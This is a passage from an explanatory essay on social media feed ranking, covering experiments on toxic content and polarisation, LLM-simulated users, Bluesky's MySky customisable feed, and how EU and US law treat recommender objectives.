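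What people read can also affect what they write. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts for six weeks, and participants' own posts became less toxic. If that effect is general, redesigning everyone's feed would have a further benefit, because each reader who writes more politely improves other people's feeds. The evidence is mixed, however. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how many posts or replies participants wrote on X, although people could write just as often in a different tone. The Bluesky experiment also found no clear change in users' behaviour.

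Creators can respond to a ranking formula without knowing what it is. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative posts and adjusted their work to suit. Creators who believe this may also choose not to delete abusive comments because they expect the activity to help their posts. A platform could therefore stop rewarding hostility and see little change until creators noticed.

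Ranking may not be the main reward for writers. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues on his blog that the largest effect on social media is the feedback audiences give to people who produce content. Even in a chronological feed, followers can applaud an attack, so a new ranking would remove only part of the reward for writing B.

### Testing whole communities

A platform could measure how authors respond to a new feed by introducing it to whole communities at once, such as countries, cities or language groups, and comparing them with communities that keep the old feed. Authors whose readers mostly belong to a community with the new feed would then face the new incentives.

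Tests that randomise whole communities need far more people than tests that randomise individuals, because members of a community resemble one another and so each adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each community and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between communities. With communities of 1,000 people and ρ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Without baseline measurements, detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take about 380,000 people in 380 communities, compared with 34,800 in an ordinary experiment. Only a platform could run a test this large, and the communities would not be fully separate because many authors have readers in several of them.

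A cheaper option is for a platform to show the civil posts of randomly chosen authors to more people for several months, then compare what those authors write with what other authors write. This would directly measure how authors respond to the reward of a larger audience, but not how readers' attitudes change once many authors respond.

Researchers can also build small platforms. In the news-site experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, each participant's choices changed the list that later participants saw, which let the researchers observe a feedback loop that tests on single feeds miss. They suggest that Facebook's MSI change can be seen as combining the two settings they tested, a larger reward for active engagement and more personalisation. But nobody wrote new articles during the experiment, and the researchers measured what people read, not whether their attitudes changed.

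### Can simulated users stand in for a platform?

A simulation can change every user's feed at once and harms nobody. Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms*, gave a language model hundreds of invented personalities based on answers to the American National Election Study. The simulated users shared news articles, and liked and commented on one another's posts, under three rankings:

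- A feed of popular posts from accounts each user followed kept conversation fairly civil, but the two parties seldom met.
- A feed of popular posts from everyone brought the parties together and made conversation more toxic.
- A bridging feed produced conversation between the parties with less toxicity.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated users who could post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform. Three familiar problems appeared: users formed partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan voices gained an advantage. None of the six remedies tested solved all three. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but strengthened the advantage of extreme voices. A bridging feed weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

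Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem comes from a loop in which emotional reposts bring an account new followers, who then see and repost more of its posts. If they are right, changing the ranking formula alone can't do much. The earlier simulation judged the tone of conversations, while the later one examined who followed whom and who got attention, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But a platform that considered only one of them could misjudge what a bridging feed achieves.

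Simulated users have serious limits as evidence. A language model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may produce a stereotype, and its training has usually made it more polite than many people online. It doesn't get bored, lose friends or earn money from its posts. Its responses can also change with the wording of the instructions or the model version. In a separate review of such simulations, Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies relied on whether the behaviour looked believable, which is a weak test.

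A better test would be to simulate an experiment that researchers have already run with people, without giving the model the results, and check whether it predicts the size and direction of each effect. Even a model that passed could fail on a feed unlike any in those experiments. For now, simulations are most useful for finding side effects that a field test should look for, such as attention shifting to a few accounts.

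## Who may choose the objective, and what can the law require?

Better measurement would not settle who should decide what a feed rewards. If a platform adopted one of the depolarising feeds, it would be deciding for millions of people that they should dislike the other party less, and many of them would never learn of the decision.

### Is it legitimate to change political attitudes?

Suppose a platform moves down post B, the invented attack on the other party's voters, because experiments suggest that readers who see fewer such posts feel warmer towards that party. Critics can call this manipulation, since the platform is covertly changing how readers feel to serve its own aim. Readers didn't ask for this, and they can't easily see that the order has changed. Jia and colleagues' participants objected to visible warnings but not to reordering, perhaps because they didn't notice it.

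The usual reply is that every ranking influences people. The researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta say in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". An engagement feed that gives replies ten times the weight of likes has political effects, and so does a chronological feed that favours whoever posts most.

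This reply shows that a platform can't avoid influencing people by leaving its feed alone, but not that every aim is acceptable. A newspaper editor can't avoid influencing readers either, but readers would object if the editor chose stories for their effect on votes.

The objection is weaker when a rule concerns how people behave in their posts. A platform can rank insults lower as a rule of conduct without claiming to know how readers should feel about a political party. The objection is stronger against a rating guide like the one Jia and colleagues used, in which posts are rated by the attitudes they would promote in readers. Telling users about the rule and letting them switch it off also weakens the objection, because the influence is no longer covert.

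### Neutrality, protest and the case for engagement

Neutrality between viewpoints can mean applying the same standard to everyone or affecting every side equally, and the two can conflict. In the experiment on X, GPT-3.5 flagged a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. To make the effects equal, a platform would have to use a laxer standard in Republicans' feeds. If it kept one standard, some Republicans would call the result biased, and they might be right if the classifier's errors caused the difference. Outsiders can check for equal standards more easily than for equal effects, by testing the classifier on pairs of posts that differ only in the party they name.

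A feed that applies the same standard to everyone can still disadvantage people with a grievance. Protest movements often begin with angry demands that most people dislike. A penalty on hostility may rank those demands lower because of their tone, and bridging may do so because the majority disapproves of them. Some critics add that conflict can drive necessary social change, and that people shouldn't have to find common ground with a group that denies their rights.

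Designers can try to separate anger from contempt. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the feed that Stray and DiResta helped to build should count anger and strong disagreement as constructive when they help people relate across a difference. A classifier may not do this reliably, so a platform could also limit the harm from misclassified posts by penalising only those from accounts the reader does not follow. A movement could then still reach the supporters who follow it.

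The argument for continuing to rank by engagement is largely distrust of whoever would choose a different objective. An engagement formula can rank posts without any assessment of what they say. Once a platform penalises divisiveness, a new owner or a government could turn the penalty against critics by changing the classifier's instructions. The benefits measured so far are also small. The reduction in polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and some people will think that too little to justify the risk.

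But platforms already have this power through their engagement weights. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, rejects the idea that engagement follows a natural pattern, because ranking influences what people post. When Facebook gave comments more weight in 2018, political parties in several countries told the company's researchers that they had responded by posting more attacks. A platform that ranks by engagement avoids one kind of judgement about content, but it still decides how much each reaction is worth.

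### Should the company or the user choose?

At present the company that runs the recommender chooses its objective. The company has the data to test a new objective and can hold its staff responsible for the results. But it also has a commercial interest in the choice, and a new owner can abruptly reverse a policy. In 2020 Facebook's leaders made a correction to the ranking conditional on how it affected the metric it was meant to correct.

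Letting each user choose would answer much of the objection about covert influence. Bluesky makes this possible because its underlying technology, the AT Protocol, lets anyone build a feed for its users. When Stray described the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to people, they most often asked whether a platform would really adopt such a feed and whether they could try it. Members of the team responded with GreenEarth, an open-source research project based at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University. In August 2026 they renamed its main feed MySky (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*).

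A settings panel shows each stage of MySky's ranking. By default, 30% of the weight on sources goes to accounts the user follows, 20% to posts those accounts liked, 25% to authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% to popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. MySky then scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is, based on qualities such as reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity and respect. AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article by Stray, explains that the two scores have equal weight unless the user changes the weights.

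The invented posts show what the control does. Suppose post A, the explanation of a housing bill, scores 0.3 for engagement and 0.7 for constructiveness, while B scores 0.7 and 0.1. If the two weights add up to 1, the final scores are:

| Weight on constructiveness | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

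A comes first by default, but a user who sets the weight below 0.4 sees B first. MySky also has a panel that shows why each post appeared.

Stray cites the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as evidence that feeds like MySky's reduce polarisation, but the rankers tested in the Challenge only loosely resemble MySky. His description of the constructiveness score lists only good qualities and no deduction for toxicity. The most similar ranker in the Challenge, Uprank Bridging, had no statistically significant effect on polarisation and, unlike MySky, did not use predicted engagement to order posts. MySky's default settings therefore need to be tested separately.

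### How many people use the choice?

Moehring and colleagues write that only a fraction of users adopt controls and that few use feeds that aren't the default, though they give no percentage. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026. In *Bluesky lost half its active users*, Lagidze (2026) cites an estimate that Bluesky's mobile app averaged 10.7 million monthly users from April to June, down from 22.1 million at the end of 2024. Bluesky (2026) reports over 43 million users in total, but that figure doesn't show how many are active.

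MySky's daily users equal about 0.6% of the Bluesky app's monthly users. If a quarter of those monthly users open the app on a given day, MySky reaches roughly 2% of that day's users. This estimate is rough because it leaves out people who use the website. Someone who picks MySky may also never change its settings.

People seem to use controls more when the controls are easier to find. Moehring and colleagues cite studies that found this. X offers its chronological feed in a tab next to the ranked one, and about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X were already using the chronological feed in 2023.

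Software that takes plain-language instructions could also reduce the effort. In March 2026 Bluesky introduced Attie, an invitation-only app that builds a feed from a user's description of what they want to see (The AI Economy, *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media*, 2026). Many Bluesky users disliked the idea of an AI product. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that Attie's account became one of the most blocked on the network within a day.

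Even if everyone used the controls, one person's choice would affect other people. A reader may sincerely want posts like B, but the voters B attacks have no say in that reader's settings. Authors also respond to their whole audience, so a feed that 2% of users choose will barely change what they write.

### Could independent providers or a public panel choose?

An independent feed provider can do the technical work for users and compete with other providers. Researchers run *Paper Skygest* (2026), a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers to more than 1,000 people a day. MySky's team invites other developers to copy its code. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) says there should be at least one open algorithm that anyone can study and that has a substantial number of users.

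Feed providers that are independent of the platform still face commercial pressure. Running MySky's whole system costs thousands of dollars a month because it has to process every post on the network. Graze is a company that helps people build feeds. Its home page, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, advertises 6,500 feeds and offers feed owners income from sponsorship. A provider that earns more as its audience grows has much the same reason as a platform to maximise engagement.

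In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a 2022 Belfer Center report, Aviv Ovadya argues that independent feeds and user choice would still reward people who seek to divide, unless the feeds used bridging. He would ask the people a ranking affects what it should reward, through what he calls platform democracy. One way is to choose a representative group at random, give its members time and evidence, and let them deliberate.

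A panel could weigh the interests of people a post attacks, which individual settings cannot do. It would also give the default more legitimacy than a company's private decision would. But a small panel can overlook a minority. If 2% of users belong to a religious minority, a random panel of 150 people will include three of them on average, with about a 5% chance of including none. Organisers can recruit more, but a handful of members can still lose every vote.

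Someone must also decide whether a global platform needs one panel or one per country, and whether the company has to follow a panel's decisions. Ovadya recommends bridging as the default, but a panel with real power might prefer ranking by engagement or in chronological order. People who support panels because they expect a particular answer would then have to accept a different one.

These ways of choosing can work together. A panel could set the default, users could change it, and independent providers could offer feeds that the platform would not build. The default would still matter most, because most people would keep it.

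### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms explain and manage their rankings but does not prescribe an objective. Article 27 requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily.

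Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. Many platforms meet this duty with a chronological feed, but the Act doesn't require one. A platform could instead score every post for hostility and usefulness and show everyone the posts in the same order.

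Bridging fits less easily, because a system that infers users' politics from their likes would probably be profiling them. EU data protection law also gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, so a platform would need a sound legal basis for such inferences.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to regulating the objective. They require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create at least once a year, and to reduce those risks. These include risks to civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. The Act lists changes to recommender systems among the possible remedies and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A regulator could use these duties against a feed that promotes hostility between groups, but it would need evidence that the ranking creates the risk, and that evidence varies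 by platform and period.

Recent enforcement has concentrated on compulsive use. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. The Commission named endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might need to change all of them. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before any final decision. In 2024 TikTok had already promised to keep out of the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos.

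Courts can also enforce users' choices. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. Facebook and Instagram had kept switching people back to the profiled version, which is one reason people use alternative feeds so little.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It would prohibit businesses from running online interfaces in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that existing consumer and data protection laws cover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would close that gap and let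 the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU.

This proposal and the recent EU KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), but turning off automatic playback would leave the ranking weights unchanged. It is also unclear whether a ban on manipulative interfaces would cover a formula that gradually changes what people want, since each post and button could look harmless on its own.

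The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights cites that figure and welcomes parts of the proposal, but argues that it leaves too much to users. Few people use the existing controls, which supports that criticism. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about the proposal's scope and coherence.

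None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act enters into force.

### Is ranking a form of speech in the United States?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to interfere with speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

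The majority also said that a platform makes editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. Under the First Amendment, a state may not override those choices to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". This reasoning protects a company's decision to move B down, and would make it very hard for a government to order the company to do so.

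The Court left open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". A pure engagement feed might fit that description and therefore receive less protection than a feed designed to reduce hostility. A state could then find it easier to restrict pure engagement feeds than to require feeds that reduce hostility. But the large platforms also use quality terms and other rules, so companies can argue that few real feeds respond solely to behaviour.

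Courts have begun to address the question in later cases about California's law on addictive feeds, which restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In late 2024 a federal district court allowed those restrictions to take effect. Moehring and colleagues report that the judge distinguished between parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as content moderation, and functional parts, such as optimisation for time spent.

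In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely upheld the result. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about each platform, so NetChoice, an industry group, could not have the feed restrictions struck down for every platform at once. But the court blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. Individual companies can still argue that the restrictions violate their own rights.

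Disclosure laws can also fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation, whose definitions are politically disputed. Requiring platforms to publish how much weight their recommenders give to replies would be different, because that is a fact about the product.

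### Liability for recommendations

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Courts disagree about whether it also covers recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that recommending terrorist content did not make Facebook its co-creator. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court refused to protect TikTok for recommending a dangerous challenge video to a child who died. The court reasoned that if a platform's ranking is its own speech, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not cover it.

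Platforms that describe ranking as their own expression therefore strengthen their defence against regulation but weaken their claim that a recommendation is only other people's speech. In 2025 a third appeals court sided with Facebook in a case about the radicalisation of a mass murderer, so the disagreement remains.

Members of Congress have proposed many bills on platforms' liability for harmful recommendations. Moehring and colleagues list several that would have removed Section 230 protection for such recommendations, but none had become law by March 2025. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require large social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent their recommendation algorithms from causing foreseeable injury or death, and would let injured people sue.

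Plaintiffs have also sued over the design of products rather than the posts on them. MediaCat mentions a US court case in early 2026 in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive products. According to DiResta and Kramer, Meta later agreed to new features and settings for teenagers in a dispute with nearly all the state attorneys general.

Liability of this kind is poorly suited to divisive content. A reader who becomes slightly more hostile to the other party has no injury to prove in court, and the harm to society has no single victim. A platform that feared lawsuits might also demote angry or graphic posts in general, including evidence of police violence and accounts of abuse.

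### Rules about process

Some reformers want the law to require a better objective. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, thinks that if GreenEarth provides a working alternative on Bluesky, policymakers could make its standard the minimum for large companies. Such a rule would have direct effects, but lawmakers would have to define qualities such as "constructive", and a new government could change the definition.

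Moehring and colleagues instead propose rules about how platforms choose and test their objectives. They designed their main recommendations with US law in mind:

- Platforms would publish the data and weights behind their rankings, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build recommenders.
- Users would get an easy choice of rankings, including one designed for long-term value, and platforms would honour what users say they do or don't want to see. Minors would get a long-term-value feed by default.
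- Platforms would continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to an independent audit.

Long-term value here means what people want on reflection, which a platform could learn from settings, surveys or deliberative panels. For countries outside the United States, the group also proposes stronger measures. Platforms would give all users a feed optimised for long-term value by default, publish samples of widely seen posts, and measure harm to at-risk groups.

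To protect trade secrets, platforms would report each weight's quartile instead of its value, so these rules could fail to reveal a large change. The weights X published in August 2026 included 0.5 for likes, 1 for reposts, 5 for replies and 20 for copied links. X could triple the reply weight to 15 without changing the order of these four, so the report would look the same. A's score would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, but B's would rise from 0.23 to 0.63.

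The group also lets platforms decide how to measure long-term value, and lists daily active use over time as one option. A company could therefore disclose that it mainly measures whether people come back, which is close to what many companies already do. Disclosure would at least let outsiders compare that choice with independent surveys of users.

Long holdouts can reveal delayed effects that a launch test misses, but 12 months may not be long enough. When Facebook removed penalties on clickbait and ad farms for some users, their activity reportedly fell after two years. A holdout also leaves authors' incentives almost unchanged, and a platform might not measure polarisation at all. Some users, even on reflection, want to see attacks on the other party, so a feed that serves their long-term preferences could still put B first.

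### Which rules could survive a challenge?

The rulings so far suggest the following prospects in American courts. Moehring and colleagues offer no guarantee that judges would uphold their own proposals.

| Rule | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must reduce partisan hostility or favour posts both parties like | Poor | The government would be replacing a platform's editorial judgement with its own |
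| Platforms may not demote posts because of their viewpoint | Poor | *Moody* rejects ideological balance as a reason to override a platform's choices |
| Platforms must limit personalised feeds for minors | Fair | California's limits survived a broad challenge, but individual companies can still sue |
| Platforms must honour users' settings | Fair | Users, not the state, decide what they see |
| Platforms must offer a feed designed for long-term value | Uncertain | The state would be requiring a new product with a loosely defined aim |
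| Platforms must publish weights and metrics | Fair | Courts are more tolerant of factual disclosures about a product, if the burden is modest |
| Platforms must run and publish long holdouts | Uncertain | The rule favours no viewpoint, but it makes a company create information as well as disclose it |

Some states have already tried disclosure. A Minnesota law passed in 2024 requires platforms to reveal how they weigh quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement, and to disclose product experiments on more than 1,000 people, along with any harmful effects. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First* offers lawmakers text they can adapt for similar bills.

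European regulators have more freedom to act, but they too must respect freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A duty to assess and reduce risks is easier to defend than an order to favour particular political content, because it lets the platform choose among remedies. The duty becomes harder to defend if officials cite a vague risk to "civic discourse" to press a platform to hide their critics. Publishing the Commission's requests and the platform's experiments would help outsiders distinguish such pressure from genuine efforts to reduce risk.
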